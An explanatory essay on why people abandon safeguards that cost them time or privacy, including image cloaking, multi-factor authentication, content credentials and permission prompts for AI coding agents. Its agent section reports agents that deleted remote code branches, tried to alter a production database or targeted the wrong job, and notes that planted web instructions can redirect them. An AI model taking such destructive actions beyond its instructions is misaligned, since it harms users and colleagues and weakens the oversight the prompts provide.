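# Safeguards That Cost the People They Protect: Why Users Drop Them and Which Ones They Keep

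## Safeguards whose costs fall on the people they protect

A safeguard is a measure that people take to reduce the chance or size of a harm. Many safeguards take something from the person they protect, usually time but sometimes money, quality or privacy. For example, an illustrator who finds commissions by posting her pictures online may not want an AI model to copy her style. Since March 2023 she has been able to run each picture through Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, before she posts it. Glaze changes the pixels slightly, so that a model trained on the picture learns a different style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, measured an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. At the slower speed, a portfolio of thirty pictures takes more than three and a half hours. The changes can also be visible, and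 stronger changes protect better but are easier to see.

The illustrator is the protected party, the person the safeguard should keep from harm. The user cost is the time, money, quality, privacy or opportunity she loses by using it. She alone bears this cost, and she does so by choice. She can leave a picture unprotected when a client is waiting, or give up on Glaze altogether, but she then bears the risk again.

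### Four cases

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from an app, a tap on a registered phone or a small hardware key. A thief who has bought or guessed the password still lacks the second proof. The account holder has to take an extra step each time she signs in with MFA, and she may be locked out if she loses her phone or key.

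Image cloaking makes small changes to a picture's pixels that are meant to stop an AI model from learning a style or a face from it. Glaze uses this technique, and an earlier program, Fawkes, used it to protect faces from facial recognition. Users have to treat every picture and rarely find out whether the treatment worked.

Content credentials are signed data attached to a media file that record its origin and edit history. They follow a standard called C2PA, named after the industry coalition that writes it. A photographer or newsroom signs the file, and anyone with the right software can check whether it has changed since.

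The newest case concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a user's goal. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Because it can misread its instructions, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, the software around it shows the developer a permission prompt, a request to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live production database.

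### What the protected party pays

The most obvious burden is the time each use takes: minutes to cloak an image, seconds to enter a code, a moment to read what an agent is about to do. Setup, such as installing the program, registering the phone and storing the recovery codes safely, happens only once, but it comes before the person has seen any benefit. The financial cost weighs more on some people than on others. Glaze is free to download, but running it at a bearable speed requires buying a graphics card if the user doesn't have one. A news publisher that wants to sign content under its own name pays hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year for a certificate, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body.

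The cloak's visible texture lowers image quality. Content credentials can expose creators' identities, because they can include details about the creators and where they took a picture. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* makes clear that not all creators want this. For somebody filming a protest, the exposure may outweigh everything else. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video, has drawn up seven scenarios in which credentials could aid surveillance or help reveal identities.

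People who protect themselves by withdrawing lose reach. An artist who takes her work offline keeps it out of future training sets, but clients can no longer see it online. Even so, 53% of the artists who post online told Shan and colleagues that they expected to reduce or remove their online work. Safeguards can also lock people out of their own accounts. An account holder who loses the phone that produces her codes may lose access to the account too. This seldom happens, but when it does, she suffers the same loss of access that she feared from a thief.

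### Who pays and who gains

A filter on a factory chimney also protects people, but the factory buys it and the neighbours breathe the cleaner air. The neighbours cannot switch it off, but the factory has little reason of its own to keep it running, so a regulator has to inspect it. Age checks on websites require adults to hand over an identity document or a face scan to keep children out, and an adult who dodges the check loses no protection. People neglect such safeguards because they gain little or nothing from them. That does not explain why an illustrator skips the cloak or an account holder refuses the second code, since the protection they give up is their own.

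Some safeguards protect both the person who uses them and other people. A thief who takes over an email account will often write to the owner's contacts next, so her second login code protects them too. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent was told to cancel the user's job, meaning a task running on shared computers, and tried to delete the job whose name matched best, which could have been a colleague's. A developer who carefully reads the approval prompt for such a deletion does so partly for somebody else, which makes her more like the adult at the age check than the illustrator.

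Content credentials are harder to classify under the definition, because the publisher pays for them and several parties benefit. According to IPTC, most of the publisher's expense beyond the certificate comes from fitting the signing system into newsroom production. In return, the publisher can prove that nobody has altered its footage since publication, and copies on other sites can be traced back to it. Platforms can use the credentials to label AI-generated pictures automatically, and readers get some help deciding what to trust.

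Whether the publisher is the protected party depends on the harm. If the harm is that somebody doctors its footage and passes the result off as the original, the publisher is protecting itself. If the harm is that a reader falls for a fake, the publisher is paying to protect the reader, much like a factory that installs a filter without being ordered to. The definition therefore has to apply to a safeguard and a harm together, because the same signature belongs to the class for one harm and not for the other. The distinction also affects behaviour, because even the publisher's own gain depends on people seeing the signature, and IPTC acknowledges that readers do not see credentials by default. The publisher pays the full cost in advance, but how much it benefits depends on whether other companies choose to show the signature.

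### The stages of use

A safeguard of this kind works only if the people it protects know about it, can use it, start using it, keep using it, and attend to it when it matters. People drop out at every stage, and the early losses can be large. *Robots.txt* is a file that website owners use to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of it. The paper also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites and found that most use hosting services that do not let the artist edit the file. Of the few artists who could edit it, fewer than 17% had asked AI crawlers to stay away. These figures come from different samples, so they cannot be multiplied together. The last figure also does not separate artists who decided against blocking from those who did not know they could. But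 lack of concern cannot explain the pattern, since many of the artists were extremely worried about AI.

Uptake is the share of eligible people who start using a safeguard. Retention is the share of those people who are still using it after a stated time, and a retention figure means very little without that time. Services can usually count the accounts that could turn on a safeguard, but not how many of the owners know about it, so a low uptake figure tends to combine people who declined the safeguard with people who didn't know it existed.

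Moderate losses at each stage can leave a safeguard protecting few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a group could use a safeguard, half of those start, 60% of the starters still use it a year later, and half of those heed it. The safeguard then protects 12% of the group, although no stage lost more than half.

A person abandons a safeguard by switching it off, leaving for a service that does not have it, or adding exceptions so wide that it no longer applies. Someone who never starts using it is a non-user. After that, people may abandon it in different ways at different stages. Setup may fail halfway, at the step that asks for a phone number. An artist may move to a laptop without a graphics card and no longer be able to run the safeguard. Others may add an exception each time they face a deadline, until the safeguard rarely applies.

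People seem to make exceptions to safeguards far more often than they abandon them. *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection* (Zou, Roundy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 902 adults in the United States about 30 recommended practices. The survey distinguished people who always followed a practice from those who made exceptions and those who had stopped. Half of those who answered about clearing browser cookies made exceptions, while no practice had an abandonment rate as high as 20%. Some exceptions are sensible, and a person who uses a second login code only for her bank account may have chosen well. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so exceptions are probably more common than the survey found.

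Zou and colleagues also grouped the practices by what they require of the user. Manual practices, such as not clicking on strangers' links, depend on the user's memory. Automatic ones, such as antivirus software, run by themselves after setup. Assisted practices require both a tool and repeated action by the user, and they had the lowest adoption. MFA, cloaking and permission prompts are all assisted practices, as are content credentials until a camera or newsroom system signs every file automatically.

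The last stage is the hardest to observe. Habituation, the weakening of attention to a repeated signal, leads to reflexive approval, in which people agree to requests without examining them, so the safeguard is on but checks nothing. A developer who approves commands all day may come to click before reading. An account holder may tap "approve" on her phone for a sign-in that a thief has started. Anthropic calls the developers' version approval fatigue and reports that many developers write blanket rules that allow whole classes of commands. Others start the program with an option that disables every prompt and has "dangerously" in its name.

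People can reach the later stages and then fall back. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) reports four rounds of interviews with smartphone users between 2014 and 2023. One participant saw no security issue in 2014, recognised a problem in 2017, was actively turning off certain behaviours in 2020, and by 2023 was "basically doing nothing at all". Eight others followed much the same path, though three participants were still taking protective measures in the last round. Only 25 people completed all four rounds, and the researchers stress that the phases have no clear boundaries. *Stage Theorizing in Behavioral Information Systems Security Research* treats such stages as idealisations, which are useful because both a behaviour and people's reasons for it change over time. Someone who gave up MFA after a lockout needs different help from someone who never heard of it, even if neither uses it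 now.

### Downloads, enabled accounts and approvals

Companies and researchers mostly publish figures that are easy to collect, such as downloads, which don't measure use. Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, three months after its release, but some may have downloaded several versions, and downloading it doesn't mean they used it. The share of an artist's public pictures that are cloaked matters more, and downloads don't measure that either. Shan and colleagues concede that a copyist can still mimic an established artist from older, untreated pictures alone.

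Counting the accounts that have enabled a safeguard comes closer to measuring protection, but still overstates it. A passkey, for example, is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer stores and uses after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, in place of a password. In 2025 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, collected data from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On average, 93% of accounts were eligible for a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. An account counts as having a passkey even if its owner still signs in with a password, and if the service accepts that password, a thief who steals it can sign in too.

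Surveys suggest higher passkey use than login counts do. Shamas (2026), the Alliance's marketing chief, reports that 75% of people have enabled at least one passkey and that 49% use them whenever they can or most of the time. A person with a passkey on only one service counts toward the 75%. Dashlane (2026), a password-manager company, finds that passkeys make up fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. Knowing about passkeys does not ensure that people use them. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of security professionals in which 87% knew about passkeys and 43% still logged in to work with a password. All these figures come from organisations with an interest in passkeys, yet they still show that passkeys are available much more widely than they are used.

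The difficulty also arises outside security. Managers who introduce AI tools at work consult usage dashboards, but *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) identifies no existing practice for determining from these records which stage of adoption a workforce has reached.

Approvals are the weakest of these measures. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. They might be clicking without reading, or they might be reading carefully and refusing the roughly one request in fourteen that is objectionable. To find out which, someone would have to know which requests were dangerous and how many of them users refused. Real examples of dangerous requests are scarce. When Anthropic tested a model that reviews agent actions in the user's place, it had 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action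 or someone flagged it later, so the set omits any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

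## When is a safeguard worth its cost to the user?

People who decline a safeguard may be careless, or they may have judged correctly that it costs them more than it saves. Let p be the chance that the harm would reach an unprotected person in a given year, L the loss she would bear if it did, e the share of the harm that the safeguard prevents, and c the yearly user cost. The safeguard pays when

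p × L × e > c

The left side is the loss she avoids in an average year. Dividing both sides by L × e gives the break-even risk, c ÷ (L × e). If her yearly risk is higher than that, she gains on average by using the safeguard.

### The price of a second code

Suppose, using invented figures, that an account holder types a second login code twice a day. At five seconds a code, she spends about an hour a year, which costs her $20 if she values her time at $20 an hour. If a takeover of her account would cost her $500 and the code stops 90% of takeovers, the code saves her more than it costs only if her yearly risk of a takeover without it is above $20 ÷ $450. That is about 4.4%, or one takeover every 22 years.

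If the service remembers her laptop and asks for a code only once a fortnight, she spends just over two minutes a year on codes, worth about 72 cents, and the break-even risk falls to 0.16%. This weakens the protection a little, because somebody who steals the laptop may get in without a code. But if e dropped from 0.9 to 0.8, the break-even risk would rise only to 0.18%. Asking less often cuts the cost by a factor of 28, while a perfect code would prevent only a ninth more harm than one with e = 0.9.

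Besides the time spent typing codes, the table includes twenty minutes of setup for the fortnightly version and, separately, a 1% yearly chance of a lockout that costs her $200.

| Version of the safeguard | Yearly user cost | Break-even risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Code twice a day | $20.28 | 4.5% |
| Code once a fortnight | $0.72 | 0.16% |
| Code once a fortnight, first year with setup | $7.39 | 1.6% |
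| Code once a fortnight, with the risk of a lockout | $2.72 | 0.60% |

Setup makes the burden of a safeguard ten times as large in the first year as in each later year, so a person who looks only a few months ahead may turn down one that would be worthwhile over five years. On average, lockouts burden a user more than typing all her codes does, although she will probably never be locked out.

The account holder can estimate c from experience and guess at L, but she can't directly observe p or e. An illustrator deciding whether to cloak her pictures knows even less. She would need to know the chance that somebody trains a model on her work, the commissions she would lose as a result, and the share of that loss that the cloak would prevent.

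### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley compared costs and benefits in this way for the security advice that companies and governments give ordinary computer users. He argued that people who ignore it are often making a sound economic decision. The externalities in the title are the indirect costs of online crime, mainly the effort people spend guarding against it.

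He argues that everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it every day, while an attack harms a small fraction of people, usually once. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up, the average user loses six minutes a year. Advice against that attack therefore wastes more time than the attack does if following it takes more than 0.98 seconds a day.

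Herley and a colleague had earlier estimated that phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords, cost its victims in the United States $60 million a year. Herley divided this among 180 million adults online and got 33 cents each, which a minimum-wage worker earned in about 2.6 minutes.

Users lost even less than that, because banks absorbed almost all of the stolen money. Wells Fargo and Fidelity promised full refunds, and a federal rule, Regulation E, limited a customer's liability to $50 if she reported the loss within two days of discovering it. The victim mostly loses the time it takes to sort things out. If that took ten hours at $20 an hour, the loss in the example above would fall from $500 to $200, and the break-even risk for the twice-daily code would rise from 4.5% to about 11%.

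The benefit of the advice was also doubtful. A strong password does not protect against a fake site or malicious software that records keystrokes. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning, which a browser shows when it cannot verify a site's identity, had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites at the time hardly ever used certificates, so almost all the warnings came from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or were badly configured.

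Finally, the demands on users add up. The US government's computer emergency team offered 51 security tips, each at least a page long. The typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so using a separate password for every site would have nearly quadrupled the number to remember.

Herley's starkest calculation concerns the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He used figures of 0.37% of users falling victim each year and ten hours of cleaning up per victim, which average out to 2.22 minutes per user per year. If checking addresses took a minute a day, each user would spend 365 minutes a year to avoid losing 2.22 minutes, and the advice would do 164 times as much harm as phishing. Counting time at twice the minimum wage, he valued the time spent checking at $15.9 billion a year and the victims' lost time at $96 million.

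He assumes a minute a day, but a user who checks the address only when a page asks for her password would need far less. Even ten seconds a week adds up to nearly nine minutes a year, about four times the harm, so his conclusion about reading addresses holds even if his inputs are far off. It applies less easily to safeguards that take little time or prevent large losses that nobody refunds.

Herley added a note warning readers not to conclude from his paper that people should stop protecting themselves. He thought much of the advice was beneficial if one ignored the effort of following it. His remedies were to find out how often each attack succeeds, aim advice at the people most at risk, and withdraw advice that no longer helps. British authorities later withdrew some such advice. *Human-centred security policy*, a University College London account of its research, traces part of Britain's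 2015 password guidance to work by the computer scientist Angela Sasse, who had calculated that the old rules amounted to memorising a new 600-digit number every month.

Herley showed that some advice costs more than it saves, and he inferred that users reject it for that reason. That inference needs separate evidence, because people would also ignore the advice if they had never thought about it or wrongly believed that nobody would attack them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to find out what people weigh and how their choices change with the risk.

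### Costs that accumulate and costs that backfire

Adams and Sasse asked people why they broke password rules in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), published ten years before Herley's paper. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from employees of one technology company, and held 30 interviews there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee explained that he had to write his password down because the company forced him to change it every month. Others used a series such as name1, name2, name3, which met the rule but made the passwords easier to guess and easier to mix up.

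These workarounds mean that c and e are not independent. Changing a password every month ought to limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, but the rule's efficacy falls if it leads an employee to stick the password on her screen. Making a safeguard stricter can therefore burden users more and protect them less.

Adams and Sasse also found that security rules clashed with the way people worked. The technology company required individual passwords for group tasks, so employees shared them. At the construction firm, employees rejected a group password for personal information such as email. Most users were careful when they saw a reason to be, such as a visible threat or information that seemed sensitive. But many misunderstood the threat. Some believed that attackers target particular individuals and would not bother with someone in their position. One manager doubted that hacking was a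 problem because he had never seen any.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) built on such findings in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewing 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. In their model, each employee weighs the costs and benefits to herself and to the organisation, and each demand uses up some of the effort she is willing to give. Once she reaches her limit she stops complying, even with a rule she would have followed had it been the only one. In her later slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse stressed that the cost people perceive matters more than the cost an observer could measure. She counted delay, mental effort and having to restart an interrupted task as costs.

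The order in which companies introduce safeguards can therefore matter as much as the safeguards' value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman will spend two hours a year protecting her accounts. Her bank introduces the twice-daily code, which takes one hour a year, and a shopping site she uses just as often introduces the same code, which takes the second hour. When her email provider also asks for a code, she refuses, although a thief who controlled her email could reset her other passwords. She would do better to rank the safeguards by the loss each prevents per minute, but the three companies never see what the others ask of her. Each has some reason to ask for more of her time than it would if they had to divide the two hours among themselves.

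The interviews for the budget model were with employees, whose security effort mainly protects their employers. An account holder has more to gain from her own care, so she may be willing to make more effort, though her effort is finite too.

Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014) measured this load at a US government agency in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*. Twenty-three volunteers, most of them researchers, kept a diary of every login for 24 hours, and the team interviewed 22 of them. The volunteers logged in 23 times on average, ranging from 4 to 40, and had trouble with about 9% of attempts. The team estimated that a login took ten seconds with a password that met the rules and about four with a password manager. The average participant therefore spent under four minutes logging in that day, which hardly seems enough to explain the frustration participants described.

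The interruption explains more of it. One participant described leaving her desk to fetch the device that generated her login code and talking to a colleague on the way. By the time she came back, she only vaguely remembered the message she had wanted to send. Some participants had refused or returned work laptops to avoid the extra logins, so when they travelled, colleagues waited days for replies. Others put off work they would have done from home. Several had also expected to log in more often than their diaries showed, which fits Sasse's view that users act on how burdensome they think a safeguard is. If each code in the earlier example took thirty seconds of useful time instead of five, the break-even risk would rise from 4.5% to 27%.

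### Do people calculate?

In the diaries and interviews, people explained their choices after the fact, so the reasons they gave may not be the ones that drove them. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested the calculation in an experiment. They recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to log in to a simulated bank account once a day for five days and earn or keep up to $5 of real money. The researchers told participants the risk that a simulated hack would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and the share of that risk that a texted login code would remove (50% or 90%). Participants then chose whether to turn the code on. Turning it on counted as rational if the expected saving exceeded the value of the time it took, at $4.97 an hour.

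In the first round 48% of the participants chose rationally, and in the second 58% did. At the highest risk the code was always worth using, and the share who chose correctly rose from 63% in the first round to 75% in the second. At the lowest risk it was never worth using, and the share rose from only 33% to 46%. These low-risk participants mostly accepted protection that was not worth the trouble. Herley thought people were good at turning such protection down, so his argument suggests they would make the opposite error. The result is hard to reconcile with another finding in the same paper, that a higher stated risk made people more likely to turn on the code, so the extent of the over-protection is uncertain. The stakes were also low, since participants spent an average of 142 seconds logging in over the first round, worth about 20 cents.

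People in the experiment knew the odds, but users outside it almost never do. Herley believed that users judge risks better than the experts who advise them. This is hard to accept for rare harms, because people have so little experience to learn from. At his phishing rate of 0.37% a year, and if everyone faced the same risk, about 96% of people would go ten years without being a victim. At a rate of 1%, about 90% would. People cannot tell from their own history which of these risks they face, yet a safeguard with a break-even risk of 0.5% is worthwhile at the higher rate and not at the lower one.

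Fagan (2017) found in a dissertation that people who reject expert recommendations commonly see less risk in doing so than people who follow them. Those who reject the advice may be responding sensibly to a low risk, or they may be making up an excuse afterwards. *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention* (2024) summarises earlier work by Fagan in which each group saw more benefit in its own choice than the other group did. If both groups face the same risk, they can't both be judging it correctly, but their circumstances may differ. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (2025) describes a study in which a significant share of mobile app users chose a stronger security measure after brief, informal instruction. If they had already weighed the risk correctly, the instruction should have changed little.

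Habit also complicates the decision. In the bank experiment, people's first-round choice explained about 35% of the variation in their second-round choice, even though the researchers had randomly assigned everyone a new level of risk. Adding the time logins had taken raised the figure to 52%, and adding the stated risks and the other conditions raised it to 61%. The new risk often called for a different choice, and many people kept the old one. But not every repeated choice is a habit, since a person who dislikes codes will dislike them in both rounds. People were also more likely to enable the code when they started with $5 to lose than when they started with $1 and could earn the rest, though the maximum payout was the same.

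This makes a person's first decision unusually important. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* likewise concludes that it is easier to support an existing behaviour than to create a new one. Someone who declines a safeguard because setup is a nuisance may keep declining it after setup becomes easy. The inequality can still show whether declining leaves her worse off, even if it does not describe how she decides.

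### Harm to others and reasons beyond the sum

The inequality includes only the user's own losses. If a thief takes over her account and defrauds her contacts, the total for society should include their losses too. Suppose her yearly risk of a takeover is 2%. With the earlier figures, the twice-daily code saves her $9 a year and costs her $20, so she is better off without it. If a takeover would also cost her contacts $700, the code prevents nearly $22 of harm a year in total, and society would be slightly better off if she used it.

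This objection barely weakens Herley's case against reading web addresses. He had already counted the banks' losses as though users bore them, and the value of users' effort still far exceeded those losses. The objection matters more for safeguards whose benefits roughly equal the effort they take. It also helps explain why a service might want its users to take more care than they would choose to.

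Users seldom seem to think this way. Fagan and Khan found that individual reasons outweighed social ones when people decided whether to follow security advice (*Why Do They Do What They Do?*, 2016). In some cases, though, people do look beyond their own interests. Adams and Sasse observed that a shared password could strengthen a team's sense of responsibility when its members saw the work as joint. An illustrator may cloak her pictures because she objects to companies using her work without permission, even if that use would not cost her any commissions.

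One could add such motives to the left side of the inequality as an extra term m, so that the safeguard is worth keeping when p × L × e + m > c. The extra term is realistic, but it lets anyone explain any choice after the fact by supposing a large enough m, so the formula stops making predictions unless someone measures the motive separately. The motive also need not depend on how well the safeguard works. A person who cloaks her pictures as a protest may go on doing so after she learns that the cloak does not work, and a better cloak may not persuade people who lack her conviction to use it.

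### From one user to a whole population

Because people differ in their risks and costs, a rule that is the same for everyone will cost some of them more than it saves. Redmiles and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical second login code for workers on Mechanical Turk. For a worker who keeps $741 in her account, a code that stops half of all hacks is worth using if her yearly risk of being hacked is above 1.5% when she logs in once a week, 2.7% at three logins a week and 4.9% at one a day. For someone who logs in daily but earns only about $52 a week there, the yearly risk would have to reach 68% for the code to be worth using.

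They then assumed, arbitrarily, that a quarter of the workers face a 20% yearly risk and the rest 1%. If all of them used the code, each thousand workers would spend time worth $275 a week to avoid $148 in losses. If only those who gain from the code used it, they would spend $32 and avoid $128 in losses. Targeting would keep most of the benefit at about an eighth of the cost, but somebody would have to know who is at high risk.

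A service that cannot sort its users this way needs a measure of how much harm a safeguard prevents across everyone who could use it:

protection = uptake × retention × attention × efficacy

Attention is the share of remaining users who heed the safeguard when it matters, and efficacy is the share of harm it prevents when they do. The e in the individual's test is the product of the two. Attention can fall as users get used to the safeguard, so e, like retention, should be reported with a date.

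This example compares two safeguards using invented figures. The first is strong but demanding. Half of the eligible people start using it, 80% of them are still using it a year later, 60% of those attend to it, and it then prevents 95% of the harm. The second is weaker but requires almost nothing of users, with 95% uptake, 97% retention, 90% attention and 70% efficacy.

- Strong safeguard: 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 23%
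- Weaker safeguard: 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 58%

The weaker safeguard prevents two and a half times as much harm as the strong one. Even if the strong one worked perfectly, its protection would rise only to 24%, because only 24% of people use it attentively. Raising its uptake to 95% would bring its protection to 43%, still less than the weaker safeguard provides. The weaker safeguard would remain more protective unless its efficacy fell below about 28%.

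The product also treats everyone as equally at risk. The strong safeguard prevents more than 23% of the harm if its users are mainly the people most at risk, and less if they are mainly cautious people with little to fear. Attackers may also adapt to whatever most people use, so the 70% could fall as the weaker safeguard spreads. Someone at high risk who pays attention is still better off with the strong safeguard, which stops 95% of the harm for her, and a service can offer it without making it the only option.

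The product also leaves out users' effort, and Herley made the same complaint about security advice in general. Suppose everyone faces a 1% yearly risk of losing $500, an average loss of $5 per person, and that the strong safeguard takes $20 worth of effort a year from each person who keeps it, while the weaker one takes $1 worth. The strong safeguard then prevents about $1.14 of losses a year per eligible person and takes $8 worth of effort, while the weaker one prevents $2.90 and takes 92 cents' worth.

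## Multi-factor authentication: effective, yet rarely chosen

MFA stops nearly all attempts to log in with a stolen password, yet few people turn it on unless an employer or a service requires it. How burdensome it is depends on which second factor they use.

### What happens at a sign-in

To sign in with a texted code, the account holder types her password, then enters the number, usually six digits long, that the service texts to her phone. Any mobile phone will do, but she must have it with her, have a signal, and wait for the message. She also has to give the service her phone number. EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that this may be the wrong choice for somebody who uses Twitter under a pseudonym. A thief can still get the code by having her number moved to a new SIM card, or by luring her to a fake sign-in page that asks for it.

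An authenticator app produces the code on the phone itself. During setup she scans a square barcode that copies a secret key from the service to the app. After that, the phone and the service each calculate

code = shortened hash of (secret key, current time)

An authenticator app and the service each compute a code by hashing a shared secret key with the time, which advances in thirty-second steps. Nobody can practically reverse the hash. Both sides arrive at the same digits without exchanging a message, so the app works without a signal. The service also accepts the previous and next codes in case the clocks disagree. The user still has to copy the digits, and if she loses the phone, she loses the secret key. A fake page can collect this code as easily as a texted one.

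With a push prompt, a user enters her password and then taps to approve or deny the sign-in in an app on her phone, instead of copying a code. The phone needs an internet connection, and she can approve a request without checking whether it is her own.

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer. When a user registers it with a service, it generates a pair of linked numbers, gives the service the public one and keeps the private one. To sign in, she plugs in the key and touches it, and it uses the private number to sign a message from the service. The signature works only for the genuine website, so a fake site can't use it to sign in as her. She has to buy the key and carry it, and she needs another way to sign in if she loses it.

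A passkey uses the same cryptography, but her phone or computer stores the private number. A thief would need both the device and her face, finger or PIN, so she gives two proofs in one action when she unlocks the passkey. She has trouble when she loses or replaces the device.

In *A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods* (2019), Reese, Smith and colleagues timed all of these methods except passkeys, along with codes printed on paper. They divided 72 people at Brigham Young University into groups of twelve, one of which used only a password, and had them log in to a simulated bank for two weeks. Participants then rated their method on a standard ten-question usability scale scored from 0 to 100.

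| Second step | Median time | Median usability score |
|---|---|---|
| None (password only) | – | 95 |
| Security key | 9.1 seconds | 75 |
| Push prompt | 11.8 seconds | 81 |
| App code | 15.1 seconds | 89 |
| Texted code | 16.6 seconds | 75 |
| Printed code | 17.2 seconds | 80 |

People rated the app code highest, although it was not the fastest method and eight of the twelve who used it had trouble entering the digits before they expired. Several people struggled to get the security key to work with their computers, and some push prompts never appeared on the phone's screen. With only twelve people in a group, small differences between the scores mean little.

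These times leave out any search for the phone before opening the sign-in page. Twenty-four participants mentioned not having their second factor at hand when they needed it. The study also left out setup, because a coordinator did it with each participant. Black Hat's *Two-Factor Authentication, Usable or Not?* (2018) describes a study of one security key in which nobody in the first round of testing managed to set up the key without guidance. Reese and colleagues later asked 30 people to set up all five methods on a Google account, and only a few struggled.

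### How many takeovers it prevents

Google studied real hijacking attempts for a year with researchers from New York University and the University of California, San Diego. Thomas and Moscicki (2019) summarised the results in *New research*. Google asked for extra proof of identity when a sign-in looked suspicious, for example because it came from a new place or device. A texted code helped block all automated attacks, in which software tries passwords from old breaches, as well as 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of attacks on chosen individuals. A prompt on the user's own device helped block 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of attacks on chosen individuals. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

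Questions the user should be able to answer, such as where she last signed in, stopped the automated attacks but sometimes only 10% of phishing, because phishers can ask the same questions on a fake page. The targeted attackers charged about $750 for an account and kept trying for a month or more. Google estimated that one user in a million faces them. For almost everyone else, having any device-based proof matters much more than choosing the best one.

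Google also explained why it did not ask for extra proof at every sign-in. In an experiment, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when asked for it, and another 34% could not recall their secondary email address. Asking only when a sign-in looks suspicious spares most people most of that trouble.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Microsoft researchers Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists examined a sample of the sessions and decided which accounts attackers had broken into. Because they could not examine every account, the team estimated the total with a method epidemiologists use for under-reported events, dividing the confirmed cases by the estimated share of all cases they represent. This gave an estimated 7.1 million compromised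 accounts without MFA, based on 15,195 confirmed cases, and about 59,000 with MFA, based on 1,525.

Attackers broke into an estimated 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. The method multiplies confirmed cases by about 470 for the unprotected accounts and about 39 for the protected ones, so an error in either multiplier would shift the result. Organisations that set up MFA probably also take other precautions, and the effect of those precautions is attributed to MFA.

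A second test in the same paper avoids both problems. It covered 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers already had the password and had tried to use it. MFA kept attackers out of 98.6% of them. Texted codes failed in 1.66% of cases, app codes in 0.99% and push prompts in 0.97%. Microsoft makes one of the apps, but texted codes also did worse than device prompts in Google's study.

The Microsoft study also gives a rough value for the risk, which users can't observe. If attackers take over 1% of unprotected accounts in five months, that is about 2.4% in a year. In the earlier break-even example, that risk is too low to justify typing a code twice a day but easily high enough to justify typing one every two weeks. An individual's email account may face a different risk, and losing it may cost more or less than the $500 in the example.

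### Who turns it on by choice

Few people turned on multi-factor authentication (MFA) when services left the decision to them. In the second half of 2020, 2.3% of Twitter users had it turned on (Cluley, *Despite all the advice, 97.7% of Twitter users have still not enabled*, 2021). The share of active users with MFA rose from 2.5% in the first half of 2021 to 2.6% in the second (X, formerly Twitter, *Account Security*). Of those who had turned it on, 74.4% used texted codes and only 0.5% used security keys (TechPlugged, *Twitter to charge for text-based two-factor authentication*). Twitter later decided to charge for texted codes.

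Not all of the other 97% had declined MFA. Many of Reese's participants wanted it on their real accounts but did not know that their services offered it, or how to set it up. Thirteen per cent said they would not use it because it was too inconvenient, while 36% said whether they used it would depend on the account.

Recent figures for consumers mostly concern passkeys, and they are much higher. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports an online survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly log in to websites or apps. Overall, 75% had at least one passkey, with national shares ranging from 64% in France to 88% in China and India. Of those surveyed, 17% knew for certain that somebody had broken into at least one of their accounts in the past year. Phones and websites now offer a passkey during an ordinary sign-in, whereas Twitter users had to find MFA in their settings,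 so the higher figure need not mean that people care more about security than they did in 2021.

Login records again show less use than surveys do. The password manager Dashlane analysed millions of passkey logins between July 2025 and June 2026. As Muncaster reported in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (2026), 57% of its users store at least one passkey, up from 40% a year earlier. Passkeys account for 28% of its users' logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. People who install a password manager probably care more about security than most people, so passkey use among all customers of these sites may be lower.

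Firms use MFA far more. The FIDO Alliance also surveyed 1,400 people who help decide how employees sign in at organisations with at least 500 employees. Only 11% reported that their employees usually sign in with a password alone. The usual method was a passkey at 30% of organisations, a password with an authenticator app at 28%, a password with a texted or emailed code at 18%, and a smart card or certificate at 12%. These are shares of organisations, so they do not show what proportion of employees each method covers. Still, nearly nine in ten of these employers have settled on more than a password, a decision Twitter left to each user.

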